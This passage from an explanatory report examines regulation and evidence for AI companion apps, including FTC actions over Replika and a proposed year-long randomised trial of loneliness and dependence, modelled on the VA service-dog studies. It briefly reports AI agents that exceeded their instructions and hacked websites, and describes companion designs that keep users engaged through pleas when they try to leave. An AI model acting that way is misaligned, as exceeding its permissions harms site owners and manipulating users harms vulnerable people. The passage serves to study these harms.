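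These are accusations, not findings. Encode, one of the three groups, said that Replika promises a girlfriend and therapist who will cure users' loneliness and treat their mental illness, but Replika's advertisements may not use those words. If Luka advertised Replika as a treatment for mental illness without trials to support the claim, the FTC's rules on evidence would clearly apply. The allegation about design is harder to judge under those rules, because an app can encourage dependence without making a false claim. But the FTC can also act against unfair practices, even without a false health claim.

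The FTC appears to have taken no public action on the complaint by early December 2026. It usually keeps investigations confidential, so the lack of public action does not show that it rejected the complaint or that Luka did nothing wrong. Replika's website now makes more cautious claims, but there is no evidence that the complaint prompted the change.

### The FTC's orders to seven companies

In September 2025 the FTC (2025) ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. The orders went to Alphabet, Character Technologies (which makes Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI, but not to Luka. The FTC issued them under a power to study an industry without a specific law enforcement purpose, and it was mainly concerned with children and teenagers.

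The FTC asked the companies about more than advertising, including how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they check for harm before and after release. Their answers could include internal tests that outside researchers have never seen.

No report from the study appears to have come out by early December 2026. Such studies often take years, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

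A separate FTC investigation is easy to confuse with this one. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed in September 2026 it was investigating several AI companies. The article describes recent incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions and hacked websites, but does not link the investigation to companions.

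### Products that make no health claim

A company can avoid most of these demands by promising only companionship. The slogan "Always here to listen" mentions no disease or measurable benefit, so the FDA has little reason to review the product and the FTC has no clear health claim to test. Most people who turn to AI for companionship use general assistants, whose makers can avoid the rules even more easily because they don't need to mention loneliness in their advertisements.

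The chatbot itself may also make claims that its maker never advertised. In June 2025 more than 20 groups asked for an investigation of character chatbots that pose as mental health professionals (Consumer Federation of America, *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation*, 2025). A user who asks such a character for therapy may be misled even if the company advertises it only as entertainment.

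At the FDA meeting, Sneha Dave of the advocacy group Generation Patient argued that the agency should regulate companions as medical devices. She said many young people with chronic illnesses already use them for mental health support without evidence that the companions are safe or effective. Diana Zuckerman, who heads the health research group NCHR, said the line between wellness and mental health is flawed because vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. The present rules also give companies a reason to stay vague, since running a trial and advertising the result invites scrutiny that a company can avoid by showing a smiling avatar and promising friendship.

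Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness chatbot called Ash, told the same meeting that well-designed products can offer real benefits at low risk and that existing FDA rules already deal with the main dangers. He has a commercial interest in this view, but there are independent reasons for caution about requiring clinical trials. Novels, music and dogs also keep people company, and nobody requires trials of them. Trials are expensive, so requiring them would favour large companies, and a chatbot may have changed by the time its trial ends. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) makes a related case against broad rules to protect children. With nearly 100 state bills already introduced, Ambrose warns of a patchwork of laws and prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

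The evidence so far better supports requiring companies to let others look for harm than requiring every companion to pass a trial before sale. Most of the average effects researchers have measured are small or uncertain, so the case for mandatory trials is not strong. At the FDA meeting, two speakers from MIT proposed that makers of AI mental health tools give independent researchers a way to test their models, including in simulated crises. If lawmakers extended this to companions with many users, the duty would apply regardless of how a company worded its advertisements. Congress or the states would probably have to create this duty, because the FDA's powers over devices do not cover software that the law defines as wellness.

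## What a convincing study of benefit and dependence would need

No randomised trial of chatbots for companionship or wellbeing has lasted longer than six weeks, so a company that wanted to advertise that its chatbot "reduces loneliness" would need a better trial than anyone has yet run. The same trial could test for dependence. It would be demanding, but researchers have already used most of the methods it needs in studies of chatbots or dogs.

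### An exact question

"Do AI companions improve wellbeing?" is too vague to test in any trial. A trial could test whether adults who often feel lonely and would like to try an AI companion are less lonely after a year's access to a particular app than after a year's access to another activity that takes as much time.

The trial has to test a particular app because a chatbot that encourages its users to meet people may have the opposite effect from one that keeps them talking to it. It should recruit people who want a companion because most others would soon stop using the app, and the trial would mainly measure their lack of interest. The result would apply only to people who want a companion, but they are the ones deciding whether to get one.

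A year covers every season and is long enough for the novelty to fade and for slow changes to appear, such as a friendship lapsing through lack of contact.

### What a trial of dogs achieved

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has shown that a long randomised trial with a demanding comparison is possible, even with live animals. Many veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) had said that service dogs helped them, and Congress ordered the VA to study whether the dogs did help.

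The first attempt, which began in 2011, was meant to compare veterans who received a service dog with veterans who had only their usual care, but just one person agreed to join the group without a dog. Two dogs bit participants' children, and about a quarter of the dogs developed signs of hip disease. Staff at the organisations that supplied the dogs discouraged veterans from reporting problems and inflated their expectations. The department stopped recruiting after about a year.

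In the second attempt, *A Randomized Trial of Differential Effectiveness of Service Dog Pairing* (Richerson, Saunders and colleagues, 2020), researchers randomly assigned 227 veterans at three medical centres to receive either a service dog or an emotional support dog. The service dogs could perform five tasks, such as turning on the lights in a dark room, checking a room for intruders and standing between the veteran and an approaching stranger. The emotional support dogs were well behaved but offered only company. For at least three months after the assignment, neither the veterans nor the study team knew who would get which kind. The researchers followed the veterans for 18 months after they received their dogs.

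The two groups did not differ in disability or quality of life, the outcomes the researchers had chosen as most important. *Therapeutic and Economic Benefits of Service Dogs Versus Emotional Support Dogs* (2023), the journal version, reports that PTSD symptoms fell by 3.7 points more with service dogs on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 80 (p = 0.036). This was one of several secondary outcomes, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Clinicians' interviews found no significant difference in PTSD symptoms, according to the National Academies' *Letter Report on Review of Department of Veterans Affairs Monograph* (2021), an outside review of the trial's economic analysis.

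The trial could not show whether either kind of dog was better than no dog. Symptoms fell by 15.4 points in a before-and-after analysis, but the difference between the groups accounts for only 3.7 of those points. The other 11.7 could be due to the company of a dog, the veterans' continuing treatment, or the fact that people who enrol at a bad time tend to improve anyway.

*Service Dogs for Veterans and Military Members With Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* compared service dogs plus usual care with usual care alone and found that the group with dogs had less severe symptoms after three months, including in ratings by clinicians who did not know who had a dog. The trial assigned dogs by position on a waiting list, not at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But the two results are compatible if most of the benefit comes from having any dog.

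### Three groups, or preferably four

A trial of a companion app needs at least three groups, including one that gets the app and one that gets a solitary phone activity, such as word games, that takes the same time. Both groups should get the same reminders and the same contact with researchers. If the app group improves more, the advantage can't come from having something to do every evening.

The third group gets help meeting people, perhaps introductions to local clubs or a partner to text. A health service could spend its money for loneliness on this instead of on AI companions. If the companion helps more than word games but less than introductions, it would still be useful to people who can't get out or who dread meeting strangers, but a poor first choice for everyone else.

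If the companion and the word games produced equal results, it would be hard to tell whether both had helped or neither had without a fourth group that carried on as usual. The VA could not recruit such a group, but a chatbot trial probably could, as the French one did. People are likely to find it easier to go without a chatbot than without a dog they had hoped for.

### Following the people who stop

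The VA researchers did not ask veterans at the start for permission to follow them if they left the programme. When they later sought approval to use data from those who had left, an ethics board refused. The researchers could therefore analyse only the 181 people who received a dog, and those people differed in several ways from the 46 who did not.

Veterans assigned to a service dog were also more likely to stay to the end (88 of 114, or 77%) than those assigned to an emotional support dog (65 of 113, or 58%). The National Academies' earlier *Letter Report on Review of Department of Veterans Affairs Monograph* (2021), on the health results, argues that comparing the groups as they were randomised is the only unbiased way to estimate the effect of the assignment.

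Researchers running a chatbot trial can avoid this by asking everyone at enrolment to agree to a year of surveys, whether or not they keep using the app. They should pay participants for answering surveys, not for chatting. People who delete the app after a disturbing conversation, or because they have made friends, are among the most informative in the study.

### How many people

To detect an effect of 0.10 SD, the 16/*d*² rule gives 1,600 people per group. Measuring loneliness at the start reduces this number, because much of the variation in final scores exists only because some people were lonelier to begin with. Borm, Fransen and Lemmens (2007), in *A simple sample size formula for analysis of covariance*, show that adjusting for the starting score multiplies the number needed by 1 − *r*², where *r* is its correlation with the final score:

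people per group ≈ 16 / *d*² × (1 − *r*²)

With *r* = 0.7, the multiplier is 0.51, which reduces the required sample from 1,600 to about 800 per group. If researchers expect 15% of participants to drop out, they have to recruit about 950 per group (800 / 0.85), or 2,850 for three groups.

| Correlation between starting and final scores | People per group at the end | People to recruit if 15% drop out |
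|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1,600 | 1,880 |
| 0.5 | 1,200 | 1,410 |
| 0.7 | 800 | 950 |

A correlation of 0.7 is plausible but perhaps optimistic. *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)* (1996) reports that scores a year apart correlated at 0.73. But *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* (Walters, Jacques and colleagues, 2019) found an average of only 0.50 across 20 trials using various health questionnaires.

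Recruiting only lonely people would also lower the correlation, because their starting scores would be more alike. If the trial took just the lonelier half of the population, a correlation of 0.73 would fall to about 0.54. A cautious team would therefore plan for 1,400 people per group unless a pilot study justified fewer.

Losing only 15% of participants in a year would also take effort. Folk and Dunn's survey and the follow-up of Character.AI users each lost more than half over about that time. Recruiting extra people makes up for the lost precision, but it doesn't reduce bias if the people who leave differ from those who stay.

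A trial with 2,850 participants would be large but realistic, since Kirk and colleagues recruited over 3,500 people for their two experiments. Paying each participant $300 over the year would cost $855,000, about a fifth of what the pet industry's research institute has spent on all its projects. Salaries and software would add to that, but one large trial of this kind could settle more questions than dozens of small ones.

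### When "no difference" means something

The choice of 0.10 SD is a judgement about the smallest effect that matters. On a 20-question loneliness scale with an SD of 10 points, it equals one point, the change when someone moves from "sometimes" to "rarely" on one question. Few people would pay for a benefit that small, but a change of that size could matter across tens of millions of users, especially if it were for the worse. It would be reasonable to ask for a benefit of 0.2 SD before recommending an app and to worry about a harm of 0.1 SD.

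Researchers have to choose the threshold before they see the results. An ordinary significance test can then show whether the effect differs from zero, and an equivalence test can show that it is too small to matter. The equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one to rule out a benefit as large as the threshold and one to rule out a harm that large. With a threshold of 0.10, the effect passes both tests if its whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.10 and +0.10.

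With 800 people per group and a correlation of 0.7, the standard error is √(2/800) × √0.51, or about 0.036 SD. The 90% interval extends about 0.06 SD (1.645 standard errors) either side of the result.

| Loneliness in the companion group, compared with the activity group | 90% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 SD lower | 0.09 to 0.21 lower | The companion helps, probably by enough to matter |
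| 0.06 SD lower | 0.00 to 0.12 lower | Unclear |
| 0.01 SD lower | 0.07 lower to 0.05 higher | Any effect is too small to matter |
| 0.12 SD higher | 0.06 to 0.18 higher | The companion makes people lonelier |

If the companion had no effect, this trial would have about a 75% chance of showing that. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 870 people per group.

Existing trials are much too small for such a test. The comparison of Replika with word games had about 77 people per group. Without adjustment for starting scores, its 90% interval would extend about 0.26 SD on either side of the result, so even a difference of exactly zero would not have ruled out an effect of 0.2 SD.

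The VA trial had the same limitation. With about 90 people per group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 SD or more. The National Academies reviewers noted that the lack of clear evidence from one study does not mean service dogs are ineffective. They also criticised the VA team for treating the 3.7-point difference as clinically important just because it was statistically significant.

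### What to measure

The main outcome should be lasting loneliness, but the usual questionnaire, the 20-item UCLA scale, may not be sensitive enough to measure the effect of companions. Rodriguez and colleagues cite an evaluation of the scale that identified six items likely to change when someone gets a pet. The evaluators also asked other researchers how pet owners and non-owners might answer, and from their responses 11 to 13 items seemed likely to differ. When the evaluators reanalysed six datasets from earlier studies, they found small differences on six items, in only two of the datasets.

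A chatbot can talk, so it may not affect the same six items as a cat. Researchers could run a pilot study to identify the relevant items for chatbots, and name them before the trial begins. They should still report the full score, because the selected items would cover only the areas where they expect improvement.

Maher, Dragostinov and colleagues point out in *Reclassifying the UCLA ‘Loneliness’ Scales* that the widely used 1980 version mixes the feeling of loneliness with people's judgements of their social network, in items such as "There are people I can turn to". If a companion eased the feeling while the network shrank, the total score could stay the same. The paper recommends a separate three-item scale for measuring only loneliness. The questionnaire should also tell people whether to count the chatbot as someone they can turn to, because users may otherwise answer differently from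 one another.

A convincing study would measure social contact separately. In the deactivation experiment, Zhao and colleagues sent participants short daily surveys about how many people they had interacted with and how long they had spent socialising. Sending these surveys for one week every three months would tire participants less than sending them every day for a year, and would be more accurate than asking people to remember their social contact later.

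The app's usage logs would show when and how much people talked to the companion. The researchers would also need to measure use of other chatbots, since people in every group can open ChatGPT at any time. If participants agreed, a browser extension like the one Zhao and colleagues used could record visits to AI services without blocking them.

To detect harms, the trial should measure depression, suicidal thoughts, sleep, and trouble at work or in close relationships. Clinicians who don't know which group each participant is in should do some of the assessments. Participants should report problems to the researchers and never to the company, given how the dog suppliers' staff behaved in the first VA study.

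The VA also inspected every dog before the second trial. Two of the 24 dogs in the first study had bitten someone, compared with 2 of 181 in the second. Richerson and colleagues call this a fifteen-fold reduction, but the rate fell from 8.3% to 1.1%, which is about sevenfold. A chatbot trial could similarly begin by testing how the companion responds to simulated users in crisis.

Even a large trial can miss rare harms. If none of 950 users comes to serious harm, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 320 (a rule of thumb divides 3 by the number of people). At that rate, an app with a million users would seriously harm about 3,000 of them, so somebody has to keep collecting reports of harm after the trial ends.

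Finally, the researchers should interview participants. Veterans in the first VA study repeatedly said that the standard questionnaires did not capture what their dogs did for them, so the VA added an open-ended interview to its second study.

### Testing for dependence

A trial that only compares having a companion with not having one can't identify which features cause trouble. Researchers should also randomise the companion's design. Kirk and colleagues have shown they can adjust a chatbot's warmth in precise steps. Researchers could similarly vary reminders that urge people to come back, pleas when they try to leave, or a daily time limit.

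To measure failed control, the researchers could ask people each month how much they want to use the app and compare the answers with the logs. Talking for 90 minutes on most nights counts as failed control only if the person wanted to stop sooner, say after 20 minutes. The word-game group should answer the same questions, because some people can't stop playing word games either. The researchers could then measure how much more often control fails with the companion than with word games, and whether sleep, work or friendships suffer as a result.

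The trial should also include a planned period without access. After the 12-month survey, researchers could randomly choose half of the companion group to lose the app for two weeks. Because this break would come after the main survey, it could not affect the main result. With 400 people in each half, the comparison could reliably detect an effect of 0.2 SD, or about 0.14 SD after adjusting for earlier scores.

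Distress during the break would not be enough to show dependence, but comparing people who lose the companion with the groups that never had one would help explain it. If they become about as lonely as those groups, they have probably just lost a benefit. If they become lonelier than those groups and stay that way, the companion may have left them less able to manage without it. Researchers should also record who gets around the block or signs up for another companion, and who phones a friend instead.

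Participants would need to know about the break when they enrol, and to have somebody to contact if it went badly. Recruiting new users has an advantage over recruiting existing ones, because new users agree to the break before they become attached. Those who later find it unbearable may still drop out, but the researchers would at least know who they were.

People with few social ties need separate study because a companion may help or harm them most. If they make up half of each group in a trial, the difference between the companion's effect on them and its effect on everyone else has twice the standard error of the overall effect. A trial built to detect an overall effect of 0.10 SD could therefore reliably detect a difference between the two halves only if it were at least 0.20 SD. Detecting a difference of 0.10 SD would take four times as many people. A separate trial that recruits only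 isolated people may be more practical.

### When researchers can't control who uses it

When researchers can't control who uses an AI companion, they can randomly assign a nudge to use one, such as a free subscription. This is called an encouragement design. Many people who get the nudge will ignore it, and some who don't get it will use the app anyway, but chance alone determines who gets it.

Suppose that 60% of people with a free subscription use the companion, compared with 20% of the rest, and that loneliness ends up 0.04 SD lower in the group with the offer. If the offer affects loneliness only by getting people to use the app, that whole difference comes from the extra 40%:

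effect on people who use it because of the offer = difference in loneliness / difference in use = 0.04 / 0.40 = 0.10 SD

Researchers call this a local average treatment effect. Zhao and colleagues included such an analysis in their supplementary material because some participants used AI when they were supposed to abstain.

The calculation is valid only if the offer itself doesn't improve anyone's mood or discourage anyone from using the app. The result also applies only to people who respond to the offer, so it would not show whether enthusiasts who would have paid anyway benefit more or become more dependent. Detecting a difference of 0.04 SD takes 10,000 people per group, or about 5,100 with adjustment for starting scores.

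A company with millions of users could easily run such a study. Many software companies already test offers and reminders on random groups of customers, so adding a loneliness questionnaire would take little extra work.

This design could also be used to study pets. Saunders and colleagues say that randomly assigning families to own a pet would be extremely challenging, but a shelter could waive the adoption fee for a random half of the people who enquire, then follow everyone who enquired.

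### Who controls the analysis and the data

Pre-registration should cover the main outcome, the smallest effect that would matter, the characteristics to adjust for and how to handle people who drop out. For example, the VA trial had a published protocol under which all participants would be analysed in the groups they were randomly assigned to, so outside reviewers could see that the final report did not follow this plan. The reviewers also asked the VA to publish the analysis code, the full statistical plan with dated changes, and de-identified data.

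Statisticians with no stake in the company should do the analysis, under a contract that lets them publish whatever they find. The company can pay for the trial, supply the app and correct factual errors. It should not be able to delay publication until the results are out of date.

The researchers also need information that only the company holds: when it changed the model or its instructions, how it tries to bring people back, and what its own tests have found about heavy users. Without a record of updates, for example, they couldn't tell whether a sudden rise in loneliness in month seven was due to Christmas or to a new version of the chatbot.

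### Objections to trials

A companion's effect over a year takes a year to measure, because people don't become lonely or make friends any faster when software improves. Models change faster than trials finish, though, which is a problem for anyone who wants a verdict on a single product. A trial of a small model from 2024 is weak evidence about a companion released in 2026.

Researchers can partly avoid this problem by testing features that outlast particular models. Kirk and colleagues found that models had become warmer by about one point a year on a ten-point scale, but the typical 2025 model was still well within the range they had tested. Their results therefore remain relevant to newer models with a similar manner. A trial could also keep enrolling people and assign each new batch to the latest version or to a comparison group that starts at the same time. A company that replaces its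 product every few months can still test it this way, though it should make only modest claims until it has the results.

Withholding a companion from lonely people in a trial would be wrong if we knew that companions helped, but we don't. They might help, do nothing or make people lonelier, as they apparently did in the French trial, so the people who get a companion may be the ones taking the risk. Nobody in the trial has to give up existing help. The VA considered it unethical to ask veterans to stop their usual treatment, and all of them continued it. Participants who go without a companion can have one at the end if it has proved useful. People in immediate danger should get proper care instead of a place in the trial, and an independent board should be able to stop the trial early.

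People don't need a trial to justify a friendship, or to justify talking to a chatbot they simply enjoy. AI companions still need trials because some are advertised as reducing loneliness, and because a company can change its companion for every user overnight to make people stay longer.

Researchers do test organised friendship. PLINY, one of the trials that Walters and colleagues reviewed, studied telephone friendship groups for people aged 75 and over. If volunteers who phone lonely pensioners have to show that their calls help, it seems reasonable to expect the same of a company that sells an AI substitute.

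### How much evidence each claim needs

A modest claim needs much less evidence than the full trial would provide. The table gives the minimum evidence needed to support each claim, assuming the study tested the product in question on the kind of people who use it.

| Claim | Least evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| "Most users say it helps them" | A survey with neutral questions that includes people who have stopped using it |
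| "People feel less lonely just after a chat" | A randomised experiment against another activity of the same length |
| "It reduces loneliness" | A randomised trial with an equal-time activity, about 950 people per group, and a year's follow-up of everyone, including those who stop |
| "It has no meaningful effect on loneliness" | The same trial, with an equivalence test and a threshold chosen in advance |
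| "It works as well as help in meeting people" | The same trial, with a group that gets such help and a test that rules out a meaningful disadvantage |
| "It treats depression" | Randomised trials in people with depression, with ratings by clinicians who don't know who used it |
| "It improves physical health" | A randomised trial that measures physical health directly |
| "It can cause dependence" | Well-documented cases in which people tried and failed to control their use and came to harm, with evidence that the companion contributed |
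| "This feature makes dependence more common" | A randomised comparison of versions with and without the feature, with measures of failed control and of harm |
| "It replaces time with other people" | A randomised trial or deactivation experiment that measures contact with others |
| "It is worse for isolated people" | A trial large enough to compare its effects on isolated people and others |
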